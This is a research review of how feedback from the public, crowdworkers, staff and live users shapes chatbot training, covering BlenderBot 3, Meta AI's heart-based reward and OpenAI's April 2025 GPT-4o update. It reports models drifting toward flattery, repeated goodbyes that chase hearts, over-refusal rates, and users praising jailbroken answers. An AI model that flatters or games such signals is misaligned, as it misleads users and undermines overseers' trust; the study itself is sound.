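A developer can also ask the public for rules and let a model apply them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology. The team recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, who had all at least heard of generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, a deliberation website. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the team removed duplicates and unusable ones.

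To choose among these statements, the team used software to sort the participants into two groups, each made up of people who voted similarly. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. One with 98% support in the first group and 60% in the second scores 0.59, even though, if the first group were twice as large, its overall support would be about 85%. The team accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

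*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score gives the smaller voting group strong influence, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of one group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement still scores 0.9.

The team then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on nine dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused to answer.

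This shows that a developer can use public input without making the model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the participants wanted, which Huang and colleagues did not measure directly. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows specific principles in its constitution. Anthropic's constitution also repeats some ideas, using the word "harmless" six times, while the team merged repeated ideas in the public's version. Some of the difference between the models could come from this editing instead of from the public's opinions.

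### Prompts, demonstrations and careless raters

Changing the prompts and demonstrations can have larger effects than changing the raters. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested open models before and after each stage of training. In one test, a model had to guess a secret word from a conversation in which one person gave clues to it. The speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian, and all spoke English.

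Before training on demonstrations, the models guessed correctly only 5 to 8% of the time, with little difference between American, Nigerian and Indian English. Training on demonstrations improved one model's accuracy by 29 percentage points on American English, 20 on Nigerian English and 15 on Indian English. The largest gap between varieties of English in any model was 17.1 points. The later training on preferences had a much smaller effect.

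Demonstrations also affected how well models performed in languages other than English. Tülu 2 was meant to be an English assistant, but about 13% of its demonstrations were in other languages, and it got better at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose demonstrations were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine. Both models got worse in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu 2's data.

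After training, all the models' answers to survey questions also moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. The nationality of human raters can't explain this shift in general, because GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for three of the four main chat models.

One of the reward models scored nearly every other country below the United States on a set of opinionated questions, but the language model trained with it didn't seem to pick up this bias. Differences between classifiers or reward models, like those in *Whose Preferences?*, may therefore shrink or disappear before they reach users.

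The versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on academic collections give a rough idea of how much the prompt mix can matter. Ouyang and colleagues call them slightly worse than the version trained only on InstructGPT's demonstrations, but contractors preferred that version's answers about 70% and 73% of the time. The collections differed from the demonstrations in answer style as well as prompts, so the prompts explain only part of the gap. The differences between demographic groups in the experiment by Ali and colleagues look small by comparison, at 3 to 5 points. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but for everyday requests a developer probably gains more from using real prompts than from balancing its contractors' demographics.

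None of these experiments varied the quality of the raters on its own. The closest evidence is that InstructGPT's unscreened contractors reached the same overall verdict as the screened ones. In theory, random carelessness does less harm than the wrong mix of people. If one in five choices in the earlier example were a coin flip, the users would choose x 46% of the time instead of 45%, and the reward model would still rank y first, whereas the raters' different mix reversed the ranking. But careless raters don't always choose at random. Someone in a hurry may pick whichever answer looks longer or more confident, and if many raters do this, the reward model will learn to prefer such answers.

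## Side-by-side comparisons of contractors, staff and users

The most direct way to find out whether contractors can replace users is to have both judge the same answers. Few public datasets allow this comparison, partly because it means showing users' conversations to strangers. One exception comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Adults in the United States could talk to it if they agreed to let Meta release their conversations for research. They could rate any of its messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and pick a reason for a thumbs-down.

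### The same messages, judged twice

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 of these conversations. Only 31% of users gave any feedback, and they reacted to about 4% of the chatbot's messages, with roughly as many likes as dislikes. The team then took samples of the messages and had three crowdworkers judge each sampled message as good or bad, with the majority deciding.

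| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Disliked, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

The crowdworkers accepted most of what users liked, but they also accepted about half of what users disliked. A like gave Meta little information, since crowdworkers approved liked messages only 7 percentage points more often than messages without a reaction. When each row is weighted by its number of messages, crowdworkers agreed with users on about 70% of the messages users had rated. If their judgments had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 49%.

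Mischievous users explain only a small part of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues separated out the conversations, about a quarter of the total, in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. In these conversations, crowdworkers called 80.9% of the messages that users had liked good, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations, so some of the likes were probably jokes or attempts to encourage bad behaviour. But even in ordinary conversations, crowdworkers approved of 54.4% of the messages that users had called nonsensical.

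Some of these users may have known something the crowdworkers didn't. Suppose a user asks who won last night, meaning a local election, and the chatbot answers with a football score. The user marks the answer as off topic, but a crowdworker reading the exchange thinks it's sensible. Other users may have pressed the wrong button or expected too much. Each conversation had only one user, so the data can't show how often a second user would have disagreed with the first. On a different task, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so ordinary disagreement could explain much of the gap.

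### Reward models from users and from crowdworkers

The team also trained reward models on the two kinds of feedback to classify messages as good or bad. It tested them on messages that three crowdworkers had judged unanimously.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' reactions | 80.7% |
| Users' reactions, without unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and reliable users' reactions | 89.2% |

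To find unreliable users, the team trained a model on part of the reactions and used it to predict the rest. They dropped users whose reactions contradicted the predictions too often. This removes careless and malicious users, along with anyone whose taste is consistent but unusual.

Crowdworkers also labelled the test set, so the test measured how well each model predicted crowdworkers' labels. On this test, the crowdworkers' labels seem much better, especially as the team had only 22,928 of them, compared with 94,428 reactions from users. But a model that had learned exactly what users like would have lost points wherever the two groups disagree. Leaving out messages on which crowdworkers were divided made the test less noisy, but it also removed many of the cases in which a user's view might matter most. A fair comparison would also score both models on reactions from users whose feedback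 was in neither model's training data.

The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because 80.7% may not be far above what a model would get by always answering "good". On a random sample of the chatbot's messages, such a model would match the crowdworkers' majority 83% of the time, though its score on the test set could differ because the mix of messages was different.

Much of the difference disappeared when the team used the reward models to train small versions of the chatbot. They had each reward model label the chatbot's past messages as good or bad, then trained the chatbot to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. The team's main reward model, which was trained on data from crowdworkers and users and on public datasets about safety, rated 83.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. That rose to 89.5% for the chatbot trained with the users' reward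 model and 90.4% for the one trained with the main reward model itself.

The reward models' accuracy differed by about 7 points, but the scores of the chatbots trained with them differed by 1 point, even though the main reward model was scoring a chatbot it had been used to train. The main reward model had a larger advantage on a second measure, overlap with replies written by members of the lab. Training with it raised the chatbot's overlap from 16.5 to 17.5, while training with the users' reward model raised it only to 16.8.

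Training directly on the users' reactions, without a reward model, worked less well. The score rose only to 85.1%, and the overlap with the lab's replies fell. Users had reacted to so few messages that the team needed a reward model to extend those reactions to the rest.

### A failure that only real conversations revealed

BlenderBot 3 also had a safety classifier, a separate model that checked the chatbot's messages and replaced unsafe ones with a stock reply. Meta had trained it on existing datasets, three from crowdworkers and one from Wikipedia discussions. Xu and colleagues tested it on messages from the public website and compared it with a new version whose training data also included messages from that site.

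The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe messages the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100.

| Test data | Original classifier | Classifier also trained on the website's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Crowdworkers' attacks on chatbots | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 84.0 | 84.4 |
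| Crowdworkers' offensive messages, ordinary | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Crowdworkers' offensive messages, written to fool a classifier | 86.2 | 78.7 |

A developer that had tested only on crowdworkers' messages would have expected the original classifier to do fairly well. But the score of 51 exaggerates how badly it did, because the same classifier had already filtered the website. Suppose a filter catches 90 of every 100 unsafe messages a chatbot writes. Users never see those 90, so the records contain only the 10 it missed. A test on those records would show the filter catching none, even though it caught 90% on the website.

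The new classifier didn't have this disadvantage, so the difference between crowdworkers and users can't explain all of the improvement from 51 to 98. It probably explains some of it, since Xu and colleagues found that users' conversations differed a great deal from the ones crowdworkers had written. The new classifier also did worse on the messages written to fool a classifier, so the developer still needs that older test.

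Meta got conversations from the website's users and paid crowdworkers to label the messages. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons divided the work in the same way.

### Feedback hidden in follow-up messages

Since most users never press a feedback button, researchers have tried to learn from what they write next. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described an early attempt, a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from a person's replies whether they were satisfied. If they seemed satisfied, the chatbot used their replies as examples to imitate, and if not, it apologized and asked what it should have said. In a sample of 200 answers to that question, 53% were replies that the chatbot could have used word for word. Training on both kinds of example improved the chatbot, but its "users" were crowdworkers told to chat naturally. People with a real problem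 to solve may be less patient with a chatbot that asks them for help.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied unpaid users in two public collections of conversations: WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where people compare models. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake (with or without a correction), and asking for something missing.

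The team labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the messages late in long conversations, and nearly all of it was negative. The sample is small, and earlier researchers had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations it includes, so the true share in LMSYS as a whole is probably lower.

Users' praise was a poor guide to the quality of answers. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. In examples the team read, users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS conversations, many of these users were trying to make the model break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that the model should never have given. Refusals don't explain users' criticism, since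 they made up less than 3% of answers whether users praised them, criticized them or did neither.

To study training, the team needed far more examples than they could label by hand, so they used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. In the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticized. The other methods used new answers by GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the original conversations. GPT-4o-mini either answered the user's request from scratch or read the criticism first and took it into account.

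The table shows the results with WildChat data on two tests, both scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions that people wrote for the test, and WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both, but their scales differ.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
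| Praised and criticized answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew criticism | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the criticism into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Taking users' criticism into account produced the best scores on MT-Bench, but much worse scores than random requests did on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and again hurt both on WildBench. For Mistral, most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback.

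Liu and colleagues suggest that because WildBench requests are clear and detailed, a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less exactly. A comparison of the new answers supports this. A reward model given only the original request scored the answer that took the criticism into account above the one written from scratch 9% of the time, and 44% of the time when it was also given the criticism.

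A user's follow-up message is strong evidence about her own situation but weaker evidence about what other people want when they send the same request. The tenant who needed a friendly two-line note could have told the model so in her next message, supplying the information the contractor lacked. But if the developer uses that message to teach the model to answer requests like hers with two friendly lines, the next tenant, who needs a firm letter, will get the wrong reply.

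A follow-up may not be a complaint. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses follow-ups to adapt a model to individual users, notes that a user may be moving on to the next part of a task or have changed their goal. For example, someone who asks for a chart and then for labels on it may have been happy with the chart. The paper assumes only that corrections improve the next answer on average.

Newer methods may extract more information from the same messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that needs no separate step to sort messages into praise and criticism. It calculates the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, once given the original request and once with the user's follow-up added. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. Suppose a user asked for a yes or no, got a paragraph,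 and complained. If the paragraph's first word had a probability of 50% before the complaint and 5% after it, the signal is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. A follow-up that only starts a new task should change the probabilities much less.

*WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on real users' interactions, without any preference comparisons from annotators, matched or beat conventional ones. Its models had 4 or 8 billion parameters and outperformed some with 70 billion. This is good evidence that conversations contain usable feedback, and it suggests that the results of Liu and colleagues were partly due to shortcomings in their method. It doesn't show that users' judgments are better than contractors', because the conventional models also differed in size and training. To show that, researchers would have to train the same model separately on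 each group's judgments of the same answers.

### Telling careful users from careless ones

A choice between two answers is easier to interpret than a follow-up, but users have no particular reason to choose carefully. Developers can test contractors with questions that have known answers, but they can't do this with users, who bring their own questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose checking users' care by taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time.

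They describe each user by an attentiveness η between 0 and 1:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 74%, a user picks the stronger model 74% of the time when η = 1, 62% when η = 0.5, and 50% when η = 0.

The developer sees only the choices, so it has to estimate how attentive users are. Cai and Li do this with a standard statistical procedure called expectation–maximization. In the simplest version there are two types of user, careless and attentive, and the procedure has four steps:

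1. Guess how common each type is and how attentive its members are.
2. For each user, use their choices to calculate the probability that they belong to each type.
3. Update the guesses. The new share of attentive users is the average of the probabilities from step 2, and each type's new attentiveness is the value that best fits the choices of its likely members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

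For example, suppose the current guess is that 80% of users are attentive, with η = 0.98, and the rest are careless, with η = 0.2. With μ at 74%, attentive users pick the stronger model 73.5% of the time and careless ones 54.8%. Someone who picked it 35 times out of 50 then has a 97% chance of being attentive, while someone who picked it 30 times has a 38% chance. The developer keeps only the data from users who are probably attentive.

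μ and η can't both be estimated from the choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or barely attentive if μ is 100%. Cai and Li therefore assume that the developer knows μ and that it is the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples, so the method still needs some paid judgments.

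The team used direct preference optimization to train a model on 50 choices from each of 400 users, and then again on only the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version in all four set-ups, by 1 to 6 percentage points. In one set-up the win rate rose from 58% to 64%, and would have reached 67% if the team had known exactly how attentive each user was. When users chose between two answers from the same model, filtering made no difference, because careful and careless users are then equally likely to pick either answer.

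Cai and Li simulated all the users in these tests with a reward model. "Attentive" users chose the answer the model scored higher, so they all had the same preferences, and the other users chose at random. The tests show that the calculation can remove random clicks, but not what it does when real users disagree.

This method could easily remove the wrong people. Suppose 80% of users pick the stronger model's answers 80% of the time. The other 20% are just as careful but prefer short answers, which the weaker model tends to write, so they pick the stronger model only 40% of the time. The method would rank them as the least attentive. With enough choices from each user, keeping the top 80% would exclude the whole group, and the stronger model's share of the remaining choices would rise from 72% to 80%. The data would look cleaner to the model's developers, and they would have no sign that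 a fifth of their users had been excluded.

Cai and Li suggest grouping users, or taking the prompts into account, when μ varies. That would help if the groups were known. The method also sometimes makes users read an answer from a weaker model so that the developer can check whether they are paying attention.

### Staff and outside contractors on the same task

Staff are easier to supervise than either users or contractors. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators at IBM for about a year. Seven worked for IBM and 40 for an outside annotation company.

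Both groups wrote conversations with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. For each turn, the annotator wrote a question, checked which passages the chatbot had found, searched for better ones, and corrected the answer. The corrected answers are a kind of demonstration. IBM wanted conversations that would be difficult for the chatbot, for testing and possibly training.

The researchers could talk to the seven staff annotators directly, through chat, email and video calls. They could reach the contractors only through a representative of the outside company, whom they met once a week. Questions from the contractors and comments on their work went through the same person.

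In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers gave feedback to both, improved the instructions and added hints to the software. The table shows averages per conversation before and after these changes.

| | Contractors, pilot | Staff, pilot | Contractors, later | Staff, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
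| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The contractors and staff performed almost equally in the pilot, but the staff then improved far more. This suggests that direct communication mattered, since a difference in ability should have been visible in the pilot too. However, the staff's later conversations were also nearly twice as long, and their lead was much smaller per answer and per question than in the totals. They corrected 92% of the answers, compared with 71% for the contractors, and found 2.3 different passages per question, compared with 1.7.

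The contractors' numbers also leave out their worst work, because their own company had rejected 309 of 800 conversations before IBM saw them. The staff annotators then reviewed both groups' work and accepted 87% of the staff's conversations and 69% of the contractors'. If the reviewed conversations were typical, only about 42% of what the contractors wrote passed both checks. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have favoured their own group. An automatic check had found a problem in 74% of the contractors' conversations that staff rejected, which suggests that most of the rejections had a reason. But it had also found a problem in 60% of the contractors' conversations that staff accepted, often after correcting them.

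Contractors took 30 to 45 minutes to write a conversation and staff took 60 to 75, but both groups took roughly nine minutes per question. Over the whole project, the 40 contractors produced about 5,000 conversations and the staff about 1,500, though the staff produced more per person.

It's impossible to say how much of the difference in quality came from being staff, because the two groups also differed in pay and experience. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour, while the contractors earned money only for accepted conversations, which rewards speed. Five of the seven staff annotators had at least five years' experience, while 16 of the 24 contractors who answered a survey had less than three. Contractors might produce similar work if a company paid them by the hour and let them talk directly to its researchers. InstructGPT's contractors, for instance, shared a chat room with OpenAI's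 staff.

The study also measured quality by the researchers' standard, which favored conversations that were long and difficult for the chatbot. Real users may ask short, easy questions. Six of the seven staff annotators were women over 60, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that the contractors asked a wider range of questions. The staff's expertise would have helped little if IBM had wanted to know what its customers ask or like, and seven people would have been far too few.

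### Matching the people to the task

Contractors can be a good substitute for users in judging which of two chatbots is better overall. Meta trained a full-size successor to BlenderBot 3, called BlenderBot 3x, with the same kind of reward model as in its earlier experiments with small models. Crowdworkers called 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's messages good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. On the public website, users liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

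Crowdworkers and users could agree on which of two chatbots is better while disagreeing about many individual messages. If crowdworkers reverse users' judgments at random on three messages in ten, a 10-point difference between the chatbots shrinks to 4 points, but the same chatbot stays ahead. However, a consistent preference for longer replies could lead crowdworkers to choose the chatbot that users like less.

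It was less clear that contractors could substitute for users in explaining what was wrong. Contractors found BlenderBot 3x to be less nonsensical and less repetitive than its predecessor, while users complained slightly more often about nonsense and repetition from the new chatbot. The users' results come from only 957 conversations. If these were as long as the earlier ones and evenly divided between the two chatbots, complaints about nonsense rose from about 22 to 30, which could easily be chance.

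Staff are the better choice for applying the developer's own standard, especially if it is complicated and still changing. Rosenthal and colleagues recommend having outside contractors write the first version and staff review it, which combines the contractors' variety with the staff's knowledge of the rules. Staff can also notice problems that users' ratings miss, as OpenAI's expert testers did before a ChatGPT update in 2025. But if staff review everything, the final data will contain only what they approve of, which makes it a poor way to learn users' tastes.

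Neither contractors nor staff have been enough to find out what goes wrong in use. Adding public dialogue datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers, did not improve the small BlenderBot models on conversations from the website. Xu and colleagues suspect that the datasets were too different from those conversations. Even a trial with members of the public can mislead. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group through advertisements, and they were much less hostile than later users. After the launch and the press coverage that followed, many users wanted to argue about politics or Meta's chief executive.

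A developer therefore needs new conversations whenever its audience changes, and these are harder to get than labels. On Meta's website, likes barely distinguished good messages from the rest. A developer that is allowed to read only a small part of what its users write will therefore probably learn more by having contractors look for failures in that part than by counting the likes it received.

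## Live products trained on their users' reactions

Meta learned little from the likes on BlenderBot 3's messages, but a larger product collects far more reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how the company trained versions of its general assistant, Meta AI, partly on the hearts that users can add to its answers. They argue that contractors who follow researchers' guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

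### From a heart to a reward

A user leaves a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, by holding a finger on the answer and picking the emoji. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up and thumbs-down partly because hearts had the strongest positive link with whether new users kept using Meta AI. For each new user, the team calculated the share of first-day answers that got each reaction, then checked whether the user was still active in the second week, adjusting for the number of prompts and image requests the user made on the first day.

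Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are small. If half of new users stay, 8% higher odds would mean that 52% stay. Earning more hearts may not make users stay, because those who enjoy chatting with the assistant are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

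The team then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They used a million examples from real conversations, each with an answer, up to ten earlier turns, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the team oversampled answers with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

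An answer gets the label 0 whether the user found it wrong, found it perfect and closed the app, or never uses emoji. The reward model therefore learns what sort of answer attracts hearts, which may not be what makes an answer good.

It did forecast hearts well. The team used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts Meta had measured when it tested those versions on users. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts. A model trained on the score may learn to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which could make the forecast less reliable.

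Finally, the team trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used two reward models built from contractors' judgments, one for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one.

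Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the results of this live test with the team's own tests of helpfulness and safety.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
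| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase in hearts and 19% to 37% for the larger one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many. The smaller increase could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one almost certainly isn't.

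The word "bye" became more common because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. In the training data, answers containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone. In one example, the assistant replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Per million answers, that version received about 280 more hearts than the version trained without them, and it used "bye" in about 20,800 more answers.

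Helpfulness scores fell by just under 5% with the lower weight on hearts and by 16% with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gap between two reward scores matters. The version with the higher weight scored 0.25 below the version trained without hearts, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, contractors would prefer its answer about 44% of the time. With the lower weight, the figure is about 48%.

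Users therefore left more hearts on answers that contractors would probably have liked slightly less. This doesn't prove that users and contractors disagreed, because nobody asked the users which version they preferred. A user who wanted a follow-up question but got a cheerful goodbye would usually leave no reaction. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts because they were linked to user retention, but they report live results for hearts, not for retention, which they list among the signals to explore in future.

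### Whose hearts they are

Users mostly leave hearts in conversations where they treat the assistant as a companion, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. Among the ten most common uses, the rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. In the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. Meta AI's users may want different things, but a reward based on hearts probably gives emotional conversations influence well out of proportion to their share of use.

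For example, suppose that 5,000 of every 100,000 answers are in companionship chats, and that users leave hearts on 50 of those (1%) and on 50 of the other 95,000. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as at Meta, but half of the hearts come from 5% of the answers.

A developer could correct this by weighting each topic by its share of use, just as it might reweight groups of raters. But people who leave a heart on an answer about income tax probably differ from the great majority who don't, and weighting by topic can't recover the opinions of people who left no reaction. The data also leaves out people whose conversations the developer isn't allowed to use.

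The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to being refused. The team tried to filter out such examples, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style, so Meta still needed contractors' judgments for the rest.

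### Contractors as judges of what users enjoy

Another team at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, developed between January 2024 and April 2025, of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers by how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including hearts, thumbs, and whether someone wrote again within ten minutes, but decided against using these predictions directly in reinforcement learning.

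They had found several ways such a reward would go wrong. Users often save their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving one when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the reward would favour long answers over questions. Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varies with the type of conversation, so a reward model can predict reactions well by recognizing a romantic role-play instead of judging the answer. Its prediction may also depend more on the user's mood earlier in the conversation than on the latest answer.

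An annotator who compares two answers at the same point in the same conversation avoids most of these problems, because the timing, topic and earlier mood are the same. Users could make such comparisons too, so the advantage comes partly from the form of the feedback, not only from who gives it. The team used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers when selecting examples for the model to imitate.

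Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Of the eight versions it released after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they used them). The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. This is some of the best evidence from a live product that contractors can predict what users will respond to. However, Meta also made other changes between versions, which may explain some of the increases. Image generation, for example, raised breadth by 1.7% when it first appeared.

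Contractors' judgments can also mislead if training relies on them too heavily. Before release, a reward model trained on users' conversations rated version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

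The conversations also had to be recent. The team trained two versions from the same starting point, one with prompts from the latest model's users and one with prompts from users of earlier models. The version trained with the recent prompts had 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth. Judgments also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in the September batch, but only 57.2% in October's. Adding the October data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%.

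The chatbot often answered Hindi prompts in English, and the reward model favoured these English answers. The team collected extra comparisons and new demonstrations to correct this, and the rate of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. Overall engagement could easily have risen while users who wrote in Hindi were still getting answers in English.

Nie and colleagues measured how much people used the characters, but not whether they were glad afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues' warning about businesses that want to keep people on their platforms applies here. If contractors learn to predict engagement, their judgments represent what users do, which may differ from what users would choose on reflection.

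### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

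OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and trained it on more recent data, among other changes. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

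Adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can lead training to favour flattery, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the honest answer trails by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training would favour flattery even though the main reward's scores have not changed.

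OpenAI changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To find out, the company would have to train the same update without that reward. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it varied only the weight on hearts. Rewarding hearts also made a model's tone warmer and more flattering, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

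Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small number of users in a live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers on OpenAI's staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company launched the new version based on the users' reactions, despite the testers' impressions.

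By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since said the launch was the wrong decision.

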